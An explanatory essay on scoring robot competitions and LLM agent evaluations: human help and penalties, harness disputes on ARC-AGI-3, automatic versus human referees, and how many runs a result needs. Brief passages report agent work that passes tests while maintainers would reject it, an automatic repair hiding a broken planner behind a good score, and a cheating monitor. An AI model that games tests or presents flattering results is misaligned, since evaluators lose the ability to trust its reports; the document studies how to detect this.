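Setting the penalty for human help is difficult. Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017) warn more generally, in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) 10 Years of Lessons Learned Put into Action*, that organisers are tempted to adjust the difficulty so that more teams finish, and that small rule changes can have unintended effects. With a two-minute penalty, for example, a team might have let its robot fall instead of spending five minutes getting it out of a car safely.

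### How a household robot may ask for help

RoboCup@Home bans remote control altogether but lets the robot itself ask for help as a last resort. Hart and colleagues require the robot to do three things:

1. State what help it needs and what the result should be.
2. Supervise the person and recognise whether they have done what it asked.
3. Verify the result by perception or by asking, without assuming that the help worked.

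A robot that can't pick up a cup might ask a person to put the cup upright in its gripper, watch them do it, and check that the gripper is holding the cup. If the robot only says it needs help, the person may do something else, and the referee may reject the request. Before the test, teams must announce at a meeting of team leaders any kind of help that the task description doesn't list.

These requirements make asking for help a skill the referee can observe. They also prevent the robot from handing the whole job to a person. From the second request onwards, the referee may stop the run if the robot keeps asking without doing anything itself. Hart and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks a person to hand it an object and later asks them to put it away.

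A robot scores zero for any step completed with human help, unless the task rules specify otherwise, but it can still earn points for later steps. If a person opens a milk carton for the robot, for example, it gets no points for opening the carton but can still earn points for pouring.

### What does each kind of help cost?

The RoboCup@Home score sheets list more detailed penalties for human help. In the restaurant test, a robot earns 100 points for reaching a customer's table. It loses all 100 if somebody guides it there, and 50 if somebody only tells it where the table is. In the laundry test, a robot earns 800 points for folding the first piece of clothing. It loses 200 if a person flattens the clothing first, and up to all 800 if a person helps with the folding, depending on how much the person does.

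If a person opens the milk in the kitchen test, the robot misses the 400 points for opening the carton itself, with no further deduction. This seems the simplest way to score help, because the referee has to record only who performed each step.

Help with spoken commands carries separate penalties. Under the rulebook, a team loses 10% of the maximum attainable score for using an operator it chose and 20% for using gestures. In the General Purpose Service Robot test, which is worth 1,490 points, those penalties would be 149 and 298 points. But the test's score sheet deducts only 20 points per command for a custom operator, or 60 for all three commands, and 50 per command for bypassing speech recognition, or 150 for all three. The league published both documents on the same day. Presumably the score sheet prevails, since the referee fills it in, but a team needs to know which penalty applies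 before deciding whether to use gestures.

The league has also changed these deductions. In 2024 teams lost 50 points per command for using a custom operator, and RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2024) listed such deductions as "Deus Ex Machina" penalties.

A team may restart once in a regular test. Restarting cancels its earlier points, but the 40-point limit keeps that loss small, and the lost time usually matters more. The limit mainly stops a team from restarting late in a run in the hope of a better score. For example, a team can't restart after its robot has earned 80 points for understanding the first command, even if the robot mishears the second.

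In the final, a team loses 50 points for a restart, but only if its robot scores again afterwards. A robot that breaks down early in a ten-minute show can therefore return with a modest penalty, which gives the audience something to watch.

### Hints, retries and steering

People help LLM agents in similar ways. An evaluator may reword an unclear instruction, restart a run that has gone wrong, or tell the agent halfway through that it is editing the wrong file. If the published result is only "solved", readers can't tell whether the agent had help.

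Banning this help would make many tests less realistic, because users do answer questions and correct mistakes. It is also better for an agent to ask which of two customers called Smith it should refund than to guess. The robot league's distinction between help the robot requests and control people impose is useful here. An agent deserves part of the credit when it notices that it lacks information, asks for it and uses it correctly, but most of the credit belongs to the person if they notice the problem first.

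A one-line log entry for each intervention could record when it happened, who started it, what the person said or did, and whether the agent checked the result. For the agent repairing the calendar program, one entry might record that the agent asked after ten minutes whether dates before 1900 matter. Another might record that the user pointed out, unprompted, that the agent had deleted the reminder feature. The evaluator can then report how many tasks the agent solved alone, how many after asking a question, and how many after being corrected.

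A natural way to count these interventions is by the time they take, as with DARPA's resets. If a programmer needs an hour to repair the calendar and the agent needs two corrections of five minutes each, the programmer has saved up to 50 minutes. But if they have to watch the agent's entire 40-minute run to catch mistakes, they have saved only 20. A log of interventions alone would leave out the time spent watching. At the DARPA Finals, too, operators were available for the whole hour, however rarely they intervened.

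Retries are easy to overlook as human help, because the person only decides to run the task again. But a person who orders another run after seeing a poor score has used information that the agent didn't have. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), which tested models on 25 puzzle games, states that nobody chose a different model for each game or repeated a game because of its score.

Wu's records of the model sessions show that Claude Opus 5 completed all 25 games with a perfect score at a cost of $777.72. Wu also reports that in one case an automatic repair hid a broken planner, so someone reading the score would have thought the planner worked. Evaluators should therefore log help from other software as well as from people.

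### One model, two scores

A harness can contain human help that someone gave before the run. Wu's games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes an extreme example of human help. The benchmark's designers released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. Nobody intervenes during the run, but all the skill is human. Another harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The designers excluded harnesses from the official results to keep such tailored help out of the comparison.

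OpenAI objected to the effect on its own models. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of its record once the text became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of deleting it, which is called "compaction", raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

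In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to report scores from both its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and a "Provider Adapter", which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, that setting made little difference, and scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% at a lower cost.

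In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for two of its rivals, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a higher score for each:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher scores for Astra and Argon come from adapters, and Fable's probably does too. If so, the choice of harness determines which model comes first. Fable leads by 11 points on the standard harness, but Astra leads by about two on the higher scores. Argon trails Fable by more than 30 points on the standard harness and almost matches it on the higher scores.

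### Is the harness part of the product?

OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and that customers get both in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, so a test without them measures something that hardly anyone uses. Robot competitions support this view, as DARPA didn't penalise teams for having better sensors or control stations. A standard harness isn't necessarily neutral either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked some features.

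The objection is convincing for general memory features, but not for every harness. The answer depends on whether customers get the same harness for their own work and whether its builders knew the test. Retained reasoning is acceptable on both criteria because it contains nothing about the games. The harness that replays human moves would be useless for any other task, so it fails both. Other harnesses are harder to judge, such as one with strategies for grid puzzles in general. A customer could buy it, but its score would be little evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar task.

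An agent may also build its own tools during a run. In a separate test where GPT-6 Astra could execute code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then extended it to handle guards and patrols. That program is the agent's own work, though a similar one from a human would count as help. When agents build their own tools, it is also harder to measure what a harness contributes, because they may rebuild it, as they did when Wu removed the harness for comparison.

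None of this requires a penalty for using a harness. RoboCup@Home has to convert help into points because it needs a single ranking, but ARC Prize can publish two scores. If ARC Prize had deducted 20% for the adapter, Astra would have scored 80%, which doesn't match its result with or without the adapter.

Both scores need labels wherever people quote them. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label them clearly. But the opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% without mentioning the adapter. ARC Prize's own list of results has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which shows Astra's 100% and Argon's 97.46%. A reader who looks only at that column wouldn't learn that Fable is ahead on the standard harness.

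## Can programs or models replace human referees?

Human refereeing takes time, and referees don't always agree, so the organisers of robot competitions and agent evaluations have handed some of the judging to software. How well this works depends mostly on what has to be decided. A program can judge whether a ball crossed a line, but it is much harder to write one that judges whether a robot was polite.

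### How far do human judges agree?

Matamoros and colleagues, who had refereed at RoboCup@Home, say that scores there often reflect the referee's view of whether the robot solved the task as the rules require. They add that referees' standards may shift over the years, so higher scores could partly result from more generous refereeing.

RoboCup@Home has also tried to score the impression a robot makes on people. In 2024 it added a social survey to its restaurant and reception tests. A year later it removed the bonus for perceived social intelligence because evaluating it at the event was impractical, according to the league's release notes. That isn't surprising when the next robot has to take its turn within a minute. The current reception test still rewards some good manners, such as looking at the person who is talking, but a referee can see these directly.

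Referees may also have an interest in the result, since they come from teams in the competition. RoboCup's Small Size League, in which small wheeled robots play soccer with a golf ball, usually takes the officials for each match from two teams that aren't playing in it. This removes the most obvious conflict, although the officials' teams may still care which opponent they face in the next round.

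The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, held from 2018 to 2022, has published figures on how closely its judges agreed. The competition was for avatars, remotely controlled robots meant to make their operators feel present in another place. Some judges operated the avatars after an hour or less of training, while others met the robot at the remote location. Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024), who include organisers, judges and members of competing teams, describe the scoring and analyse the results in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*.

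At the semifinals, each avatar went through three scenarios worth 30 points each, including a business meeting and a museum visit. Twenty of those points depended on the judges' impressions, which they recorded by answering 20 questions on a five-step scale from "never" to "always". The other ten were pass or fail. At the finals in November 2022, the avatars attempted ten tasks for one point each, and the judges answered five questions, also worth one point each. The share of points that depended on impressions fell from two thirds to one third.

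The organisers had found that many of the questions no longer distinguished between the teams. For example, the judge at the far end could understand the operator in 96% of semifinal entries. Judges had also interpreted the five steps differently, so the organisers reduced the number of steps to three. Judges who had operated more avatars tended to score more consistently, and the organisers chose the most experienced to operate the avatars in the finals. Because a clumsy judge could make a good robot fail, they also estimated each judge's skill as an operator and gave every team a pair of judges with roughly the same average skill.

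Twelve teams completed two runs at the finals, and for most of them the judges' points changed by half a point or less between runs. This is weak evidence of close agreement, because the judges' points in these teams' best runs were all between 3.5 and 5, which left little room for disagreement.

A separate 23-question survey of the operating judges is more informative. On nearly all questions, two ratings of the same avatar typically differed by 0.9 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation across all ratings was between 1 and 1.6, so two ratings picked at random would typically differ by √2 times as much, or about 1.4 to 2.3 points. The judges therefore agreed better than chance, but not closely. Some of the difference probably reflected real changes in performance, because a team could repair or improve its robot between runs. The judges agreed considerably more on the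 top four teams than on the rest, and Hauser and colleagues suggest that judges may differ in how harshly they criticise a weak performance.

The judges' points affected the ranking less than one would expect from their one-third share of the total. Among the twelve teams, task scores ranged from 5 to 10, and no team ranked above one that had completed more tasks. The top four completed all ten tasks, and ranking them by time alone would have given the same order. A component of a score can affect the ranking only to the extent that it varies between competitors, whatever its share of the points.

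Hauser and colleagues also report a serious objection to the change, namely that the finals had very little social interaction and arguably missed the competition's original purpose. The organisers had set out to encourage the feeling of being somewhere else, which they could score much less consistently than the use of a drill.

### What can an automatic referee decide?

The European project RoCKIn automated measurement but left judging to people. Its organisers used cameras to track and log the position of parts of the robot, such as its base or wrist. They also built a "referee box", a computer program that started and stopped the robot and received the scores. But Lima and colleagues explain that a human referee watched the run, enforced the rules and told an assistant at the computer what to enter.

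In a simulation, a program can do more because it can read the exact position of every object. Wellacott, Nault and colleagues (2021), in *Test Framework for a Virtual Competition Testbed*, built a virtual referee for the European Robotics League's household tasks when the pandemic kept teams out of the real test apartments. In its one scenario, Granny Annie summons the robot and asks for a box of crackers. When the robot reports that it has finished, the virtual referee gives one point if the box has left the kitchen island and another if it is next to Granny Annie.

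An automated referee that checks only the crackers' final position would give full marks to a robot that knocked over a chair on the way, whereas a human referee would penalise it. The simulator also records the chair's position, so Wellacott and colleagues could add a check for it, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

The Small Size League has gone much further in real matches. Shared cameras track coloured patterns on top of the robots, and every match must have at least one automatic referee, a program that detects offences and reports them to the software controlling the game. The rules of the RoboCup Small Size League define many offences precisely enough for a program to apply. For a collision between opponents, the program takes the difference between the two robots' velocities and calculates how much of it lies along the line between them:

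|(v₁ − v₂) · u| > 1.5 metres per second

Here v₁ and v₂ are the robots' velocities and u is a vector of length 1 that points from one robot to the other. If the relevant speed is above the limit, the faster robot has committed a foul, or both have if their speeds are within 0.3 metres per second of each other. A robot that drives straight into a stationary opponent at 2 metres per second commits a foul. If it hits the opponent at an angle of 60 degrees instead, the relevant speed is 1 metre per second and play continues. A human referee could hardly estimate the relevant speed by eye, particularly with up to 22 robots on the field.

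Several automatic referees can supervise the same match, and the league may settle conflicting calls by majority vote. A vote helps when one program has a bug, but not when all the programs are wrong for the same reason, for instance because the shared cameras have mixed up two robots. Anyone who offers a new automatic referee must publish its source code and announce it at least three months before the competition, which gives teams time to look for faults or bias.

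The human referee can override any automatic decision. Some decisions also start with a person:

- **Goals.** The program reports only a possible goal and halts the game, and the human referee decides whether to award it.
- **Pushing.** The referee has to judge which robot is exerting force on the other, while the cameras show only how both of them move.
- **Holding the ball deliberately.** This depends on what the robot was trying to do.
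- **Unsporting behaviour.** The referee chooses a penalty according to how serious it was.

Goals are fairly easy to detect, so the league probably involves a person because so much depends on each one. A soccer match may have only a few goals, so a short halt for each disrupts the match little. The software counts minor fouls without stopping play and gives a team a yellow card after every third one.

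A team can also challenge a ruling. Each team gets three challenge flags per match and uses one for every challenge, successful or not. If the ruling was correct, the team also loses one of its timeouts. The league therefore takes time to review a ruling only when a team feels strongly enough to use a flag and risk a timeout. But as with complaints in the junior league, no team will challenge a mistake in its own favour.

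### Code that passes the tests

For an LLM agent that writes software, the closest equivalents to automatic and human referees are tests that run the finished code and maintainers, the people who decide which proposed changes go into an open-source program. METR has twice compared test results with maintainers' judgments.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff examined 15 of its attempts, one per task, and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time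 the original work took.

The sample was very small, and METR's staff were judging on behalf of maintainers who may have been more lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a much better comparison. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

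METR also checked the maintainers by giving them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these again. Without this check, a reader might have blamed every rejection on the models.

The maintainers accepted work of a known standard only 68% of the time, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this correction, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

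The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the bug. They also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. They accepted only 68% of the old human changes but rated about 85% of them at least four fifths of the way there, so much of their inconsistency was about finishing touches. When METR counted any change more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models still scored about half as high as they had on the tests, so strictness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

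These figures matter here because a program and a qualified person gave very different scores to the same work. They don't establish what current agents can do, because the newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human programmer normally would. METR also says better instructions might solve many of the problems.

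Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers usually write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found valid work for only one issue. But people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so the rate may be higher elsewhere.

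### Can a model judge research?

No program can test whether a research paper is good. Model judges are attractive for this task because they can read a paper in minutes and comment on its reasoning. To know whether their verdicts are reliable, an evaluator has to compare them with verdicts from experts in the subject.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers by separate research teams, along with six days and $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8. An author from each team then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a leading conference. Both reviewers rejected the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. In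 one case, the agent tried a few ways to detect a problem from a model's internal workings, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method would work.

These human judges were experts, but they weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and published the reviews so that other experts could disagree. Anonymous review by strangers can also be unreliable. The study cites two experiments in which a major conference had two separate committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

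The agents also had models review their drafts, using both a subagent that saw only the finished paper and outside reviewing tools. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was much more lenient than the others and recommended acceptance for early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The subagent accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. If an evaluator had used only one of these reviewers, the score would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

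The model reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the inference that because a few methods had failed, all possible methods would. But they listed the serious faults among numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats to their papers when they should have changed the experiments. A human referee who listed forty faults without saying which one mattered would be similarly hard to learn from.

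Both papers were bad, so this study can't show whether the stricter model reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. Kirgis and colleagues also needed some good papers for comparison, like METR's 47 accepted changes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a related problem. Its AI reviewers gave an agent's papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop and judged them below the standard of a main conference, but these reviewers hadn't been calibrated against human decisions, so readers can't tell how much to trust the verdicts.

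### Sixty percent of 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests model judges more directly, by having them decide which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. Afterward, agreement was 68% on the judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence. Some of the earlier disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal. The final benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

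The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, or about 55 of the 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested several models, so the top score could be partly luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models' judgment.

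Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, and presumably too little to whether the research was worth doing. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

The human figure of 77% is an estimate for pairs that the designers selected because researchers had clear preferences about them, so it is weak evidence of how well researchers agree on ordinary proposals. This selection makes sense for a benchmark, because a model can't be marked wrong on a question that experts can't settle. But even a model that reached 77% would have shown good judgment only on the easier cases.

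### Where human review is worth its cost

Programs should score whatever they can measure, such as a position, a time limit or the contents of a file. They are cheaper than people and apply a rule the same way on every run. A person still has to write the rule and check that it measures what it should, as the maintainers' reviews show.

Model judges are more useful for directing a person's attention than for giving the final score. AISI used its cheating monitor this way. If an evaluator wants a model to give scores, the model should first grade a set of good and bad work that experts have already graded. This would reveal a judge that rejects everything or one that is too lenient, like the reviewing tool. Several judges can vote, but if they share a bias, a unanimous verdict is no more reliable than a single judge's. The soccer programs have the same problem because they all rely on the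 same cameras.

Human review is most valuable where an automatic score is high, because that is where METR found most of the errors. An evaluator doesn't need to read every run to correct for them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and the tests pass 600 of them. A reviewer reads 60 of the passes, chosen at random, and accepts 30. The reviewer also reads 40 of the failures and accepts one. The estimated number of real successes is

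600 × 30/60 + 400 × 1/40 = 310

The success rate is then about 31%, compared with 60% from the tests. With so few runs reviewed, the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 39%, which is still far below 60%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the runs that passed the tests, so any further reading should start with those. The reviewer should still read a few failures to catch tests that reject good work.

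This calculation works only if reviewers choose runs at random. If they read only the runs that a model judge flags, they will find more faults per hour, but they can't estimate how many remain in the runs they didn't read. A sensible evaluator would review some random runs and some flagged ones, and keep the two sets of results separate.

Reviewers need checking too. The evaluator can include some work of known quality without telling the reviewers which it is, as METR did, and have two people review some of the same runs separately. If the reviewer in this example also rejected a third of good human work, 30 acceptances out of 60 would look much better. When two reviewers disagree, a short discussion may resolve a misreading. If they still disagree, the evaluator should publish both verdicts, because a single score would suggest more certainty than the experts have.

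## How many runs does a trustworthy result need?

Even when a referee scores a run accurately, the result can be mostly luck. The same robot may deliver the coke one day and drop it the next, so organisers need several runs to judge how good it is. They also have to decide how to combine the scores, and this choice can change who wins.

### From one run to nine

RoboCup@Home's early tests normally happened once, while RoCKIn allowed three to five runs of each task. Amigoni and colleagues write that only the best of these runs determined the winner.

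The European Robotics League went further and required teams to enter at least two tournaments a season. Many of these took place in research laboratories, where there was more time than at a public event. *About the ERL and ERL Scoring*, by Basiri, Lima and colleagues, describes the spring 2016 tournament in Lisbon, where each team could attempt a task nine times. The organisers scored each team by the median of its best runs, up to five. For the season score, they pooled these runs from the team's two best tournaments and took the median again. However, the league's *ERL Emergency Scoring and Standings 2017/2018* used each team's best run instead.

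RoboCup@Home now counts the best of up to three tries at each of its four main tasks. The restaurant test still happens only once, in a place the organisers don't disclose in advance. Hart and colleagues also let a team bring two robots and switch between them for different tries, so its best scores may come from different robots.

### Why count the best run?

According to the rulebook, teams repeat tasks so that they have more than one opportunity. A robot can fail because of a loose cable or a bad network connection, and with only three tries, averaging would let that accident affect the final ranking. Counting the best run also encourages teams to take risks. A team that already has a decent score in the kitchen test can let its robot try to open the milk carton, because a failed attempt won't lower its score.

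Teams also work on their robots between runs, so the runs don't all test the same system. *Final Scores*, a record of results from the European Robotics League's 2017 season, lists four runs in which team HEARTS's robot identified the type of object correctly in 0%, 10%, 70% and 90% of cases. The average, about 43%, is far from the robot's performance at either the start or the end of the event. Another team, BARC, improved from 50% to 80% over the same four runs.

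This is a good argument for ignoring early failures, but a weaker one for counting only the best run. If a robot does well on the second day and badly on the third, its best score may reflect luck more than repairs.

### Two robots that look the same

Suppose robot A completes a task in 60% of its runs and robot B in 90%, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
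|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in a single run | 60% | 90% |
| Succeeds at least once in three runs | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| Succeeds in all five runs | 7.8% | 59.0% |

If robot A fails 40% of its runs and robot B fails 10%, A will fail five times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). When only the best of five runs counts, the two robots will therefore tie about 99% of the time, and a tie-break such as speed will decide the winner, even though A fails four times as often as B.

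A single run each isn't much better. B succeeds while A fails in 36% of cases, A succeeds while B fails in 6%, and they tie in the other 58%. But if each robot has five runs and the organisers count the successes, B finishes ahead 79% of the time and A 6%. This takes no more arena time than the best-of-five rule, which discards most of the information from the runs. Requiring five successes out of five also discards information, and would put B ahead only 54% of the time.

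### A median of the best runs

The European Robotics League scores a team by the median of its best five runs out of nine, which is just its third-best run. A robot that completes the task half the time has a 91% chance of completing it at least three times in nine, so its official score would usually be that of a complete run.

The European Robotics League's *ERL Professional Scoring and Standings 2018/2019* (2019) shows how much the rule can matter. At Koblenz in March 2019, robots from two German teams had to fill a box with parts for manual assembly. This time the league used the median of each team's best three runs, which is its second-best run. The numbers below are achievements per run, sorted from best to worst:

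| Team | All runs | Best run | Median of best three | Median of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homer | 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| b-it-bots | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The teams had the same median, and Homer won because it had fewer penalties. Over all the runs, however, b-it-bots did better. When each b-it-bots run is paired with each Homer run, b-it-bots has more achievements in 27 of the 56 pairs and Homer in 11, with 18 ties. Fifteen runs are too few to be sure which robot was better, but someone who needed a box filled every day would want to see the results of every run.

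RoboSub, a competition for underwater robots, uses a different rule in its semifinals. According to RoboNation's *Autonomy Challenge Scoring*, only a team's last run counts, and the team gives up its earlier points as soon as its vehicle leaves the starting position again. A team with a decent score therefore has to judge whether its robot would do better next time. This tests how well the builders know their robot, but it tests reliability poorly because a team can stop after a good run. If each run either succeeded or failed, a team with robot A and five tries could end on a success 99% of the time.

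### What can five runs establish?

Suppose a robot succeeds in four runs out of five. Its observed success rate is 80%, but its true rate, the one you would find after thousands of runs, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For small numbers of runs, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

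[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Four successes in five give a range from about 38% to 96%, which includes the true rates of both robot A and robot B. Even five successes in five leave a range from 57% to 100%. Forty successes in 50 runs narrow the range to between 67% and 89%. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many runs.

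Each robot would need about 30 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B at the usual 5% significance level. The General Purpose Service Robot test takes seven minutes, so 30 runs would take three and a half hours per team, and over 50 hours for 15 teams, without counting the time between runs. Amigoni and colleagues called for a serious analysis of how many runs a robot experiment needs, but a competition hardly has time for 30 runs per robot, even to compare two robots as different as A and B.

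### Once in k tries, or every time

In AI agent testing, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both are the success rate.

An evaluator who has run a task n times and seen c successes can estimate both by counting groups of k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

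C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, where n must be at least k. Suppose an agent succeeds in six runs out of ten and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three runs, four contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. Cubing the observed 60% success rate would give 22% for pass^3, but this shortcut overestimates the true value on average. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates each figure for every task and averages over the tasks.

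Pass@k suits work in which somebody can easily check each attempt and discard the failures. If an agent searches for a mathematical proof and a program can verify it, one success in ten attempts is as useful as ten, apart from the computing spent on the failures. Pass^k suits work in which every attempt has consequences. An agent that issues refunds can't send five versions and let the company keep the best, and a household robot that drops a glass on the first try can't undo the damage by trying again.

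The case for pass@k also depends on tests that reliably reject wrong answers. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, but each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing the tests. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed, so retrying mostly exposes weaknesses in the tests.

Two agents with the same average score can differ widely in pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, and pass^5, the share solved in all five. If one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both average 50%. With five runs, the first has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second scores 50% on both. A user could learn which tasks to give the second agent, but would have to check everything the first one did.

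### How much do LLM agents vary?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that papers, model releases and leaderboards typically run an agent only once per task. To find out how much this matters, they tested three openly available models in two harnesses on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each pairing of model and harness at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

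The best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A new agent could therefore appear to beat an old one by two or three points when nothing had improved. The number of rounds needed to detect a real difference is roughly

16 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation between rounds and d is the difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, so each agent needs about nine rounds to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect a difference of one. Thirty-six rounds of 500 tasks are 18,000 runs per agent. A ten-point difference will usually show up in a single round.

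Evaluators sometimes try to remove the variation by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it should always choose the most likely next word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that this didn't work, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which word is most likely. Setting the temperature to zero also lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

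An overall score can be steady while the results of individual tasks change between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical rounds in which a mid-range model's overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. Of the benchmark's 32 cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some rounds but not others. These unstable cases were half the benchmark, although the paper calls them a small set.

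On harder tasks, an agent can solve far more problems at least once than it solves every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent three times on a set of planning and optimisation problems. On the 34 hardest, the average success rate was 13.7%. The agent solved 11 of them at least once but only one all three times. One of the three rounds was chosen because it resembled the main results, so these figures may understate the variation.

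With so few rounds, a comparison can easily rank two agents in the wrong order. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in software systems. With a weaker model called Luna, OpenAI's Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three rounds, and a rival agent scored between 66% and 71%. If the researchers had run only one round of each, Codex could have led by as much as ten points or trailed by as much as nine.

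The same experiment shows how a best-of score can hide progress. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, Sol, the share of cases that an agent solved at least once in three rounds rose by only two to seven points, but the share that it solved sometimes but not always fell from about a third to 7 or 8%. Most of the improvement was in reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) has a smaller example. Claude Opus and Qwen tied with a best score of 0.80 on processing an expense claim, but Qwen got 0.10 on another run.

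### Comparing in pairs when conditions change

Repeated runs are easy to compare only if conditions stay the same, and in a robotics laboratory they rarely do. The light changes during the afternoon, a gripper wears down, and somebody replaces the mugs. If one robot runs on Monday and its rival on Thursday, the difference between their scores includes the effects of these changes.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, dealt with this by running systems in pairs. They compared seven policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Evaluators at seven academic institutions, all using the same type of arm, carried out each comparison in four steps:

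1. A central server picked two policies at random and didn't tell the evaluator which ones they were.
2. The evaluator arranged a scene and chose a task.
3. The evaluator ran both policies, one straight after the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
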